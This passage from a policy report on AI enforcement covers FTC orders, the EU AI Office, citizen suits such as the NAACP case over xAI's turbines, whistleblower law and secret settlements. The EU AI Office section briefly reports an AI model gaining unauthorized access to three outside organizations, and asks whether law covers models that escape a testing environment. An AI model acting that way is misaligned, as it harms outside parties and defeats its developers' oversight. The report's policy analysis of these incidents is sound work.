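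### The Federal Trade Commission and the president

The United States has no general data protection authority, and the FTC does part of that job. Its AI cases have mostly concerned false claims about products. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer," agreed to pay $193,000. Workado said its tool could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy, but the FTC said independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general text.

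The FTC usually cannot win a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order, often through a settlement, before it can seek penalties, and then only if the company breaks that order. A developer that makes misleading safety claims for the first time may therefore face only an order, and this kind of order had no detectable effect on the paper mills.

A regulator can also abandon an order it won in a settlement when its leadership changes. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI tool could produce detailed customer reviews with little input from the user. The order banned the company from selling such a tool. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The decision was defensible, since two commissioners had argued from the start that the law does not ban a tool merely because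 someone might misuse it.

Congress tried to limit this kind of political change when it designed the FTC. The commission typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The reason given in Slaughter's termination letter was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

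Slaughter and Bedoya both sued, but Bedoya withdrew to look for other work, NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* reports. Slaughter continued and lost on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot give protection from dismissal to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection.

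The ruling lets a president dismiss a commissioner for suing a favored AI company or for refusing to sue an unpopular one. The practical change may be small. The law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges points out that the White House already had significant influence over the FTC's enforcement agenda, and that much depends on how future presidents use their power. The minority party could also lose its seats, which may matter more. A dissenting commissioner can tell the public that the agency has dropped a good case, while outsiders rarely have enough information to do so.

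Supporters of the decision reasonably argue that an elected president should answer for how agencies enforce the law, but voters are unlikely to choose a president over one neglected AI case. Congress also has little room to work around the ruling. In a separate case, the Court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. But a federal AI regulator that investigated and sued companies would resemble the FTC much more than a central bank. The decision does not apply to state agencies or to the EU.

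### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office is the first regulator with broad powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to the European market, as well as impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers, so even a developer whose models are harmless cannot safely ignore a request.

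The office began quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that pose systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) received additional questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the office's approach before August had been very cooperative.

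More than 30 providers received requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set of questions about safety and another about copyright. The copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. The office questioned a whole industry, including companies that no one had accused of anything, which neither private plaintiffs nor attorneys general did in the cases described so far.

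The EU AI Office then faced a harder test in the Hugging Face intrusion. It asked OpenAI about that incident and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

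It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether it applies to models that escape a testing environment, and lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so OpenAI could argue that its agent was still in testing. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from development, and this duty would achieve little if it began only at release. The exclusion would also be a weaker defense if the model was already on sale.

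By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. A proper investigation of a frontier developer could take a year or more, so four months is too short to call that a failure. But the paper-mill evidence suggests that requests and warnings will have limited effect until companies see that the Commission is willing to impose a penalty.

The public has less power over the AI Office than over a data protection authority. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a right under the Act to complain about its developer, but an ordinary person who uses the new complaint channel cannot require the office to make a decision. The office is also part of the Commission, which has to consider trade relations with the United States as well as AI safety. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a trade dispute could delay a case against an American developer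 without giving a public reason.

### New York's office and a proposed federal board

New York will soon have a much smaller version. The RAISE Act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Hochul's staff have said the office will assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports. But the office will still need the attorney general to sue a developer that abandons its safety framework.

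The choice of department has some advantages, because its staff already examine complex companies and its cybersecurity rules require banks to report serious incidents within 72 hours. But experience examining banks only partly prepares the staff to judge whether a model can deceive its developers. The office also has no record yet, and its value will depend on whether it follows up on incident reports or simply files them.

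The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on September 24, 2026, would create a more powerful body. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). In Case C, where a developer saves $5 million by ignoring a safety commitment, the maximum penalty for one violation would cancel the saving after 20 days. If the board had a one in four chance of catching the breach, the expected penalty would take 80 days to match the saving. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, though, the president could probably dismiss the board's members at will.

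### Staff, money and independence

An AI regulator must hire from the same small group of experts as the companies it oversees, and the companies pay far more. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research funding and industrial policy rather than enforcement. Governments can exempt technical posts from normal pay scales, or pay independent evaluators for individual tests. Evaluators help only if they don't get most of their income from developers, who could deny them further contracts after an unfavorable report.

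People also move between regulators and developers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the study of SB 53 by Singer and colleagues, one writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge in both directions, and nothing suggests that any of these people acted improperly. But an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to antagonize it. A move in the other direction drew an objection from noyb in 2025, when the Irish government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of its three data protection commissioners. The usual remedy is a waiting period of a year or two before an official can work for a company they regulated, or handle a case about a former employer. But a long waiting period would discourage some of the best candidates from joining the regulator.

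An agency that depends on an annual budget can lose its staff without any change in its legal duties. New York reduces that risk by charging large developers for the office's costs. If the office costs $10 million a year and five developers share the bill equally, each pays $2 million, less than 0.4 percent of the revenue that qualifies a developer as "large." Developers could still lobby to keep the budget small, so the statute should set the fee by formula rather than by yearly negotiation.

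Political direction is the hardest problem to solve. Legislatures can make some enforcement compulsory, but regulators may still do little where they have discretion. Federal law required regulators to inspect each major paper mill at least once a year, and they carried out an average of 1.1 inspections per mill. Fines were discretionary, and regulators imposed few. California later removed some of that discretion by setting a minimum penalty of $3,000 for each serious breach of a water discharge permit.

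An AI statute could similarly require a yearly examination of every large developer and an automatic penalty for each day that an incident report is late. Automatic penalties would work for missed deadlines and missing documents, because identifying them takes no judgment, but not for disputes about whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. The regulator needs discretion to decide those disputes, and a government that wants to protect a company can use that discretion to do nothing.

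## Letting people other than the victim sue

A legislature that fears the government will protect a company can let private people bring the case instead. It must then decide who may sue, what they can win and whether the government can stop them. American environmental law has relied on such lawsuits for more than 50 years. A pending case against Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is testing whether the government can end them.

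### How a citizen suit works

Congress wrote the first citizen-suit provision into the Clean Air Act in 1970 and modeled the Clean Water Act's 1972 provision on it. The plaintiff is usually an environmental group suing on behalf of its members. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own pollution reports.

Suppose a group finds that a paper mill has exceeded its limit. Under the Clean Water Act, the group must notify the mill, the EPA and the state, then wait 60 days before suing. The mill can use that time to fix the problem. The EPA or the state can also sue the mill, and while either is "diligently prosecuting" a case in court, the group can join that case but not start its own.

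If neither sues, the group can go to court. The judge can order the mill to comply and can impose a civil penalty, which goes to the US Treasury. Under the Clean Air Act, the judge can redirect up to $100,000 of the penalty to projects that benefit public health or the environment. If the two sides settle, the judge must wait 45 days before entering a consent judgment, to give the government time to object.

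The group keeps none of the penalty, but if it wins, the judge can make the company pay the group's lawyers. The judge in the *Bartz* class action increased the lawyers' fees to reward them for the risk of losing, but the Supreme Court held in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992) that judges cannot do this in citizen suits. A group with a 60 percent chance of winning can therefore expect to recover, on average, only $600,000 of every $1 million it spends on lawyers. Citizen suits therefore depend on donors, which limits their number but also discourages people from suing for profit.

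The wording of the "diligently prosecuting" rule matters because a company may prefer to be sued by a friendly regulator. In 1992 the group Friends of the Earth notified Laidlaw, which ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, that it intended to sue. Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let Friends of the Earth continue. If the statute had blocked citizen suits whenever the state had filed any case, the judge would have had to dismiss the group's suit.

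### When the violation is already over

In *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), a meat-packing plant had repeatedly exceeded its water pollution limits, but its last recorded violation came several weeks before the plaintiffs sued. The Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act does not allow citizen suits over violations that are entirely in the past. Congress later amended the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that they were repeated.

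Standing also limits these suits in federal court. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had missed years of deadlines for reporting the hazardous chemicals it stored. It filed the overdue forms after an environmental group sent notice that it planned to sue. The group sued for penalties anyway, and the Supreme Court held that it lacked standing because penalties paid to the Treasury would not make up for the late forms.

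Two years later the Court was more generous to plaintiffs in Laidlaw's case. The incinerator had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times, but the trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. The Supreme Court held that people who had stopped fishing or swimming there because of reasonable concerns about pollution had a sufficient injury to sue. It also held that penalties paid to the Treasury can help such plaintiffs by discouraging a company from continuing to pollute.

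These rulings would make a federal citizen suit over frontier AI difficult. A developer that releases a model without a promised safety test completes its violation on the day of release, so a statute worded like the Clean Water Act would not cover it. A late incident report would raise the same problem as the forms in *Steel Co.* A neglected safeguard would leave no one in the position of the swimmer who avoids the river, unless courts accept that a person can reasonably change how they live out of concern about an AI model.

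A state legislature has more freedom, because state courts can apply looser rules on standing. It could let a watchdog group sue over a single past violation, but it would have to say so clearly, or a judge might apply the usual injury requirement.

### Fourteen years against Exxon

Organizations can outlast individual plaintiffs because staff and members can leave without ending the case. The environmental groups Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in December 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, near Houston. Some homes were within 2,000 yards of the complex's fence.

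Exxon did not dispute the violations. Texas rules required the company to record them, and it agreed to spreadsheets listing thousands between October 2005 and September 2013. These violations released nearly ten million pounds of pollutants. Most of the later history is in a concurring opinion in the Fifth Circuit's *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil Corporation* (2024).

| Year | Court | Result |
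|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Trial court | No penalty, because only a few days of violations qualified |
| 2016 | Appeals court | Reversed; the trial judge had read the Act too narrowly |
| 2017 | Trial court | $19.95 million for 16,386 days of violations |
| 2020 | Appeals court | Sent back to decide which violations could have injured the groups' members |
| 2021 | Trial court | $14.25 million, based on 3,651 days |
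| 2022 | Appeals court | Affirmed |
| 2024 | Full appeals court | Affirmed by nine of 17 judges |
| 2025 | Supreme Court | Refused to hear Exxon's appeal |

The count of violation days exceeds the number of calendar days because one day can include several violations. Exxon argued that the groups' members had connected their injuries to only five pollution incidents, which lasted 40 days in total, and that it had already fixed the causes of all five.

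The full appeals court took 18 months to decide, then explained itself in a single paragraph, in which it conceded that "justice delayed is justice denied". In *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn’t Want to Decide Who*, the lawyer Seth Jaffe (2024) counts only one of the 17 judges as favoring the 2021 judgment. Seven preferred the larger penalty from 2017. The law on standing is therefore about as uncertain as it was before the groups spent 14 years on the case.

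The penalty is still the largest ever imposed in a Clean Air Act citizen suit, according to the Harris County Attorney's Office's *Harris County Attorney Menefee Responds to Supreme Court Decision Rejecting ExxonMobil Appeal* (2025). It equals about $3,900 per day of violation. ExxonMobil earned $33.7 billion in 2024, or more than the whole penalty every four hours. The groups showed that a private organization can carry a case against one of the world's largest companies to the end, but ExxonMobil's rivals may also have learned that they could postpone a modest penalty for more than a decade.

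### Whether private suits replace public ones

Citizen suits would add little enforcement if each one led a regulator to drop a case of its own. In *Private citizen suits and public enforcement*, Langpap and Shimshack (2010) tested whether this happens. Private groups and regulators both pursue the worst polluters, so to isolate the effect of the suits, the two economists looked for court-related differences that would affect private lawsuits but not directly affect what regulators do. They found that citizen suits led regulators to monitor more but impose significantly fewer sanctions.

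That is a mixed result for deterrence, since fines reduced violations at the paper mills far more than inspections did. If a citizen suit only replaces a state's fine with a similar penalty, companies have no more reason to comply than before, though taxpayers save the cost of a case. The finding is less worrying for duties like those in SB 53, because a citizen suit cannot replace public penalties where the state imposes none.

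Citizen suits are also unevenly spread. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found that most environmental litigation takes place in the D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Environmental plaintiffs also sue the federal government far more often than they sue private companies. Groups evidently sue where they have offices and where judges are sympathetic, and they may prefer one case that changes a national rule to many cases against individual factories. A polluter in a state with few environmental groups is less likely to be sued. Location would matter less for frontier AI, since the few large developers offer their models everywhere.

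Lawyers for industry accuse the groups of opportunism. Beveridge & Diamond (2018), an environmental law firm that advises companies, argued that citizen suits had lost their "laudable moorings" as an aid to government enforcement, and cited a 2006 estimate that someone received a notice of intent to sue every day. One notice a day is not many for a country the size of the United States, and notices often don't lead to lawsuits. But a small company may pay a group's lawyers to settle a weak claim because defending it would cost more. The 45-day review of consent judgments helps expose such deals only if government officials read the judgments.

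### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has used these rules against an AI developer. In June 2025 it gave notice that it intended to sue over the gas turbines powering xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In July the county health department granted the permit xAI had requested months earlier for 15 of the turbines.

xAI then expanded a few miles away in Southaven, across the Mississippi border. That state's environmental regulator told the company it needed no permits for turbines there, on the grounds that each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports the NAACP's allegation that xAI had at least 27 turbines on the site by April 2026. Together they could generate 495 megawatts and, by the NAACP's estimate, emit about 1,700 tons of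 smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. In October its lawyers put the figure above 5,000 tons.

The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later, on April 14, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The environmental law groups representing it, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, say that xAI installed more turbines after receiving the notice. The NAACP wants a court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Nine days of a single violation could cost xAI more than the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53.

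On June 15 the US government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. According to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand dismissal. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act lets the United States join any citizen suit "as a matter of right" and that this includes the right to end it. It also argues that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, so a private group cannot pursue penalties payable to the Treasury against the government's wishes.

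The government also invoked national security. In an official declaration, it said that US forces had used xAI's Grok model to help strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that cutting the model's power supply would harm military operations. Mississippi opposed the lawsuit too, citing its economy. But the Justice Department also argued that the judge had no authority to review its reasons. Under that view, the government could end a citizen suit for any reason, including to protect a company.

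Giving the government priority has some support. Rosser and Perkins (2022), in *Supplement or Supplant*, point out that Congress intended the government to be the primary enforcer of environmental law and blocked citizen suits where the government was already acting. But the government was not prosecuting xAI at all. Harvard's environmental law program noted that the Justice Department largely did not explain in its brief how a rule about diligent prosecution could cover a decision not to prosecute.

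Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the lawsuit but could not dismiss it on its own. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would allow that, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). A federal appeals court had already refused to halt the case. The Justice Department responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the government can end the lawsuit, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

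On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She wrote that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources of pollution and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reports that she confirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the statute. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional. Brown answered that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so they are not using the president's power.

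By early November no court had decided whether xAI broke the law. The company can fairly complain that it faces huge penalties for doing what the state regulator said was legal. But a judge setting a Clean Air Act penalty must consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply, so Brown could order pollution controls while imposing little or no penalty for the period when xAI relied on the state's advice.

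The Justice Department may do better on appeal. Several judges on the same appeals court raised similar doubts about citizen suits when they dissented in the Exxon case, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*. If their view prevailed, citizen suits would no longer work against a company the government had decided to protect, though they would survive against companies it was indifferent to.

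### Who sues, who gets paid and who can stop it

Other laws share out the same powers differently.

| Law | Who can sue | Who gets the money | How the government can stop a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US False Claims Act | Anyone with evidence, usually an insider | The government, less 15 to 30 percent for the whistleblower | Dismiss it after a hearing |
| California's Private Attorneys General Act, since 2024 | Usually an employee who suffered the violation | 65 percent to the state, 35 percent to employees | Act against the employer first |
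| California's Unfair Competition Law, since 2004 | Anyone who lost money or property | Customers get refunds; no penalties in private suits | No such power |
| EU Representative Actions Directive | Approved consumer groups | Consumers, if the group seeks compensation | No direct power, though a state can withdraw its approval of a group |

### Paying whistleblowers

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War and punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money. A whistleblower files a lawsuit in secret, and the Justice Department then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the department takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. Whistleblowers filed 979 of these lawsuits in the 2024 fiscal year, a record at the time.

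Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can drop a case only if the court and the Attorney General both consent in writing, so a company cannot end the matter by paying one person privately. The government can also dismiss a case over the whistleblower's objection, which discourages opportunistic claims. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the government can do so even if it stayed out of the case at first, and that judges should nearly always grant the dismissal. Congress wrote this power into the False Claims Act but not the Clean Air Act, which is a good reason to doubt that the government has the same power against the NAACP.

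The False Claims Act can enforce some duties even when breaching them hurts nobody. A former cybersecurity executive at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne accused the company of misrepresenting its compliance with federal security requirements to win contracts. The government declined to take over the case, but the whistleblower went to trial, and in 2022 the company settled for $9 million without admitting wrongdoing. He received $2.61 million of that. An AI developer could face a similar case if it lied to a federal agency about how it protects its model weights, but not if it lied only in its public safety framework, because then it would not have asked the government for money.

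The large rewards create a constitutional problem that citizen suits can avoid. Whistleblowers sue in the government's name over the government's losses, so Judge Brown's reasoning in the xAI case does not protect them. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a doctor's lawsuit over alleged overbilling of Medicare, the public health insurance program, ruling that the doctor was acting as a federal officer without being properly appointed. The doctor and the government appealed, and other courts have upheld the Act against such challenges. The federal Constitution's rules on appointing officers do not restrict state governments, so a state could offer rewards for AI whistleblowers with less risk that a court would strike down the whole system.

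### Employees who sue for the state

California has done something similar for labor law since 2004. The Private Attorneys General Act, or PAGA, lets an employee sue for civil penalties that the state could have collected. The employee must first notify the state labor agency, which can itself investigate the employer. A judge must approve any settlement, and the agency receives a copy of the proposed terms.

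Under PAGA, employees who settle their own claims can still sue for penalties on the state's behalf. Justin Kim, a training manager at a restaurant company, accepted $20,000 for his own wage claims. The company argued that he could no longer sue for penalties because it owed him nothing. In *Kim v. Reins International California* (2020), the state's Supreme Court ruled that he could. The law required a plaintiff who had suffered a violation, and Kim had suffered one even though the company later paid him. In 2023, the same court decided that an employee who must take personal claims to private arbitration can still go to court over violations against colleagues.

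But a plaintiff who represents the state can also settle too cheaply. When one driver agreed to settle a PAGA case with the ride-hailing company Lyft for $15 million, two others with overlapping cases objected that this was too little. In *Turrieta v. Lyft* (2024), the California Supreme Court held that they had no right to intervene. That leaves the judge and the state agency to protect the public, and neither knows the case as well as the other plaintiffs do.

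Employers mainly complained that the penalties were out of proportion to the harm. The standard penalty was $100 per employee per pay period. An employer with 500 staff and 26 pay periods a year could therefore owe $1.3 million for a technical mistake that cost nobody any money. Until 2024, an employee who had suffered one violation could also sue over unrelated ones that affected only other people.

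Business groups collected enough signatures for a ballot measure that would have replaced PAGA, but withdrew it in June 2024 in return for a compromise. Plaintiffs must now generally have suffered each type of violation they sue over. An employer that had taken all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice pays at most 15 percent of the penalty, and one that takes them within 60 days afterward pays at most 30 percent. In the example, those limits would cap the $1.3 million penalty at $195,000 or $390,000. The reform also raised the employees' share of penalties from 25 to 35 percent and let judges order employers to change their practices.

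The reduction for reasonable steps would suit AI safety rules because it rewards a developer for checking its own compliance before anyone complains. PAGA may already apply to part of SB 53. The legislature put that law's protections for safety employees in the Labor Code, which PAGA enforces, so employees could arguably sue a large developer that had no anonymous reporting channel. At $100 per pay period, a year's violation affecting 50 employees would cost the developer $130,000 before any reduction. The rest of SB 53 is outside the Labor Code, so PAGA doesn't cover it.

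### Why California stopped suits by uninjured people

Until November 2004, California went much further, letting anyone sue a business under its Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even if they had lost nothing and never dealt with the company. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike under the law in 1998, alleging that it had made false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled in 2003 and agreed to pay $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories. Under the old rule, a watchdog could have sued an AI developer over false safety claims.

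Others used the law for something close to extortion. The Trevor Law Group, a small firm in Beverly Hills, sued large numbers of auto repair shops and restaurants over minor violations, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. Its client was a corporation that the lawyers had effectively created to bring the suits. Most of the defendants were small businesses, and some of the owners spoke little English. Settling was cheaper for them than hiring a lawyer. The state sued the firm, whose three lawyers gave up their licenses in 2003.

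Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who have "suffered injury in fact" and lost money or property. It also required anyone suing on behalf of others to meet the conditions for a class action. Attorneys general and other public prosecutors kept their power to sue without an injured customer. The measure stopped the Trevor Law Group's method, but it would also have stopped Kasky. A narrower reform could have required judges to approve every settlement or plaintiffs to notify the attorney general first. Either requirement would have made mass demands for a quick payment much harder.

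California's courts have since made it slightly easier for organizations to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' organization had spent staff time responding to an insurer's allegedly unlawful policy. The state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet Proposition 64's requirement of lost money by diverting staff from other work to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The mission must exist before the dispute, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count.

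The ruling could help a group such as the Midas Project, which spent time examining OpenAI's compliance with its safety framework. The group would have to show that this work was more than preparation for a lawsuit, and that SB 53's rule leaving penalties to the attorney general does not bar private suits for other remedies. Even if it won, it could get only a court order, since private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. No court has ruled on such a claim.

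### Approved groups in the European Union

The EU tries to prevent opportunistic lawsuits by controlling who can sue. Under the Representative Actions Directive, which countries have had to apply since June 2023, each member state approves organizations to bring cases for consumers. To sue in another member state, an organization must be a nonprofit with at least 12 months of public work protecting consumers, be independent of business interests and disclose its sources of funding. Austria and Ireland approved the privacy campaign group noyb in late 2024.

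An approved group can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without naming an injured consumer or showing that the company was careless. When the group seeks compensation, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people living abroad must always opt in. The loser generally pays the winner's costs. A company's competitor cannot fund a case against it, and courts can reject funding that might influence the group's decisions.

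The AI Act is on the list of laws that these groups can enforce. It is unclear how far they can enforce it against developers of general-purpose models, because the Act lets only the Commission supervise those developers' duties. A consumer group could more safely rely on privacy or consumer law, as one in Germany did before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied. In May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused within weeks, finding on a preliminary view that the training was lawful. The association still got a court to consider the question before the training began, without waiting for a user to suffer a loss.

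These safeguards also leave few organizations able to sue a large developer. A consumer association that risks paying the other side's lawyers will hesitate to start a case it might lose. The problem is worst in Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. Irish law generally forbids outside investors from funding lawsuits, and an approved group can charge each consumer who joins no more than €25. If 10,000 people joined, the group would raise at most €250,000, which would not pay for a long case against a company such as Meta or OpenAI.

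## Writing settlements that last after the parties leave

Private plaintiffs, attorneys general and regulators settle most of their cases, and the people who brought a case usually move on afterward. The settlement's written terms determine whether the company still has to behave differently a year later.

### Public or secret terms

Most of the evidence in a lawsuit never reaches the public. A company gives the plaintiff's lawyers its documents under a protective order, which bars them from sharing anything confidential. The two sides usually agree on this order, and Stanford Law School researchers found that federal judges granted 95 to 97 percent of such agreed orders. A document can become public when a lawyer files it in court to support an argument, but the judge may seal the filing. If the parties then settle, there is no trial to make the evidence public, and the settlement may bar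 the plaintiff from discussing the facts.

Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) examined the 115 largest groups of defective-product lawsuits that federal courts had consolidated over 20 years. The groups contained nearly 250,000 individual death and injury lawsuits. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in 55 of the 115, according to Claims Journal's *How Plaintiff Lawyers Help Corporate America Keep its Secrets* (2019). In 85 percent of the cases with sealed safety evidence, the judges gave no explanation, although most courts require one. These figures cover sealed court filings but not confidential settlements, which are much harder to count because the parties rarely file them with a court.

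One of the sealed records concerned the painkiller OxyContin. West Virginia sued its maker, Purdue Pharma, in 2001 for misleading doctors about the drug's risks. In 2004 a judge ruled that Purdue's internal documents could convince a jury, and the company settled almost immediately for $10 million, which by 2008 was less than two days of OxyContin sales. The documents stayed sealed. They showed that the drug often wore off before the 12 hours Purdue advertised, and that sales staff told doctors who raised concerns to prescribe larger doses. Purdue kept advertising 12-hour relief.

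In 2016, after someone leaked the documents to the *Los Angeles Times*, the public learned what they contained. Reuters counts 245,000 overdose deaths in the 12 years before then. Secrecy can't explain most of those deaths, because the epidemic had spread to heroin and other illegal drugs. Nobody knows how many prescriptions an earlier release would have prevented. Purdue says it gave the drug regulator everything it asked for.

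The Remington 700 hunting rifle shows the effect of secrecy more clearly. From the early 1980s, judges sealed evidence that its trigger could misfire, a defect the company had known about since the late 1940s. In 2014 a judge in a class action refused to seal the documents, and Remington then recalled the rifles. By then, nearly 200 people had died in accidental shootings blamed on the trigger, though some may have died before the secrecy began.

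In the Purdue case, West Virginia agreed to the secrecy. Its chief deputy attorney general at the time said the office had accepted sealing to get the evidence without a long court fight. Public enforcement therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

A settlement can at least include an exception to confidentiality that lets the plaintiff's lawyers show safety evidence to regulators. In a later case against Purdue, a Mississippi lawyer asked to send 21 documents to the drug regulator, and the judge refused. Since 2016, the US road safety agency has encouraged judges to allow this kind of sharing. A family suing a chatbot company could use the same exception to give the company's safety tests to an attorney general while keeping their child's conversations private.

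### What confidentiality offers victims

Some secrecy protects victims. Levine (2019), a Reuters reporter who worked on the investigation, told Congress that courts have legitimate reasons to protect medical records and trade secrets. The lawyer Gloria Allred, who has represented many victims of sexual harassment, says many of them don't want relatives or future employers to know what happened. Another victims' lawyer, Debra Katz, argues that banning confidential settlements would stop many people from coming forward.

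Developers can also pay victims to keep a settlement secret. In Case A, where a chatbot has seriously harmed a child, an even split of the settlement range gave the family $2.5 million. If secrecy is worth another $3 million to the developer, its maximum rises to $6.5 million and an even split gives the family $4 million. A ban on secrecy would then cost the family $1.5 million to protect strangers. Defendants also say that publicity about payments attracts weak claims, and that without secrecy they would have less reason to settle quickly.

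### Laws against secret settlements

Texas and Florida began restricting secrecy about public dangers in 1990. Florida's law voids any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard". It applies mainly to dangerous products, so it could arguably cover a settlement over a chatbot, such as the one between Character.AI and Megan Garcia. But *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Florida Senate review found people seldom invoke the law and rarely use it against private settlements. Congress has considered similar bills for decades without passing one.

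The #MeToo movement against sexual misconduct led 16 states to restrict secret settlements in harassment or discrimination cases. New York allows secrecy if the victim prefers it, so a company can refuse to pay anyone who doesn't say they want it. California's STAND Act, which has applied since January 2019, voids terms that hide the facts of a sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination claim. The parties can still conceal the amount, and the victim can ask to remain anonymous.

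To test whether California's ban discouraged settlements, Engstrom and colleagues analyzed more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles before and after it took effect. They compared changes in the affected types of case with changes in other types. Filings may have fallen slightly. At most a modest share of cases took longer, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that the parties fought harder. They also interviewed 22 lawyers from both sides, who said settlement amounts had held steady or risen.

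These results count against the prediction that defendants won't settle without secrecy, but they don't show that secrecy has no effect on what defendants will pay. The ban covers only claims filed with a court or agency, so a company can still buy silence before a claim is filed. The small fall in filings is consistent with more companies doing so. The pandemic also disrupted workplaces and courts midway through the study.

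Bullock and Hersch studied a similar ban in New Mexico and reported more filings and fewer settlements. Engstrom and colleagues object that the state produced too few cases to support that conclusion. One of the three datasets contained only 17 New Mexico arbitrations over more than four years.

California's approach would suit AI injury cases fairly well. A developer could keep the payment confidential and a family could keep its name private, but neither could promise to hide how the product failed. The legislature would also need to cover claims settled before a lawsuit is filed, since a developer that expects publicity has good reason to settle early.

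### A private contract or an order

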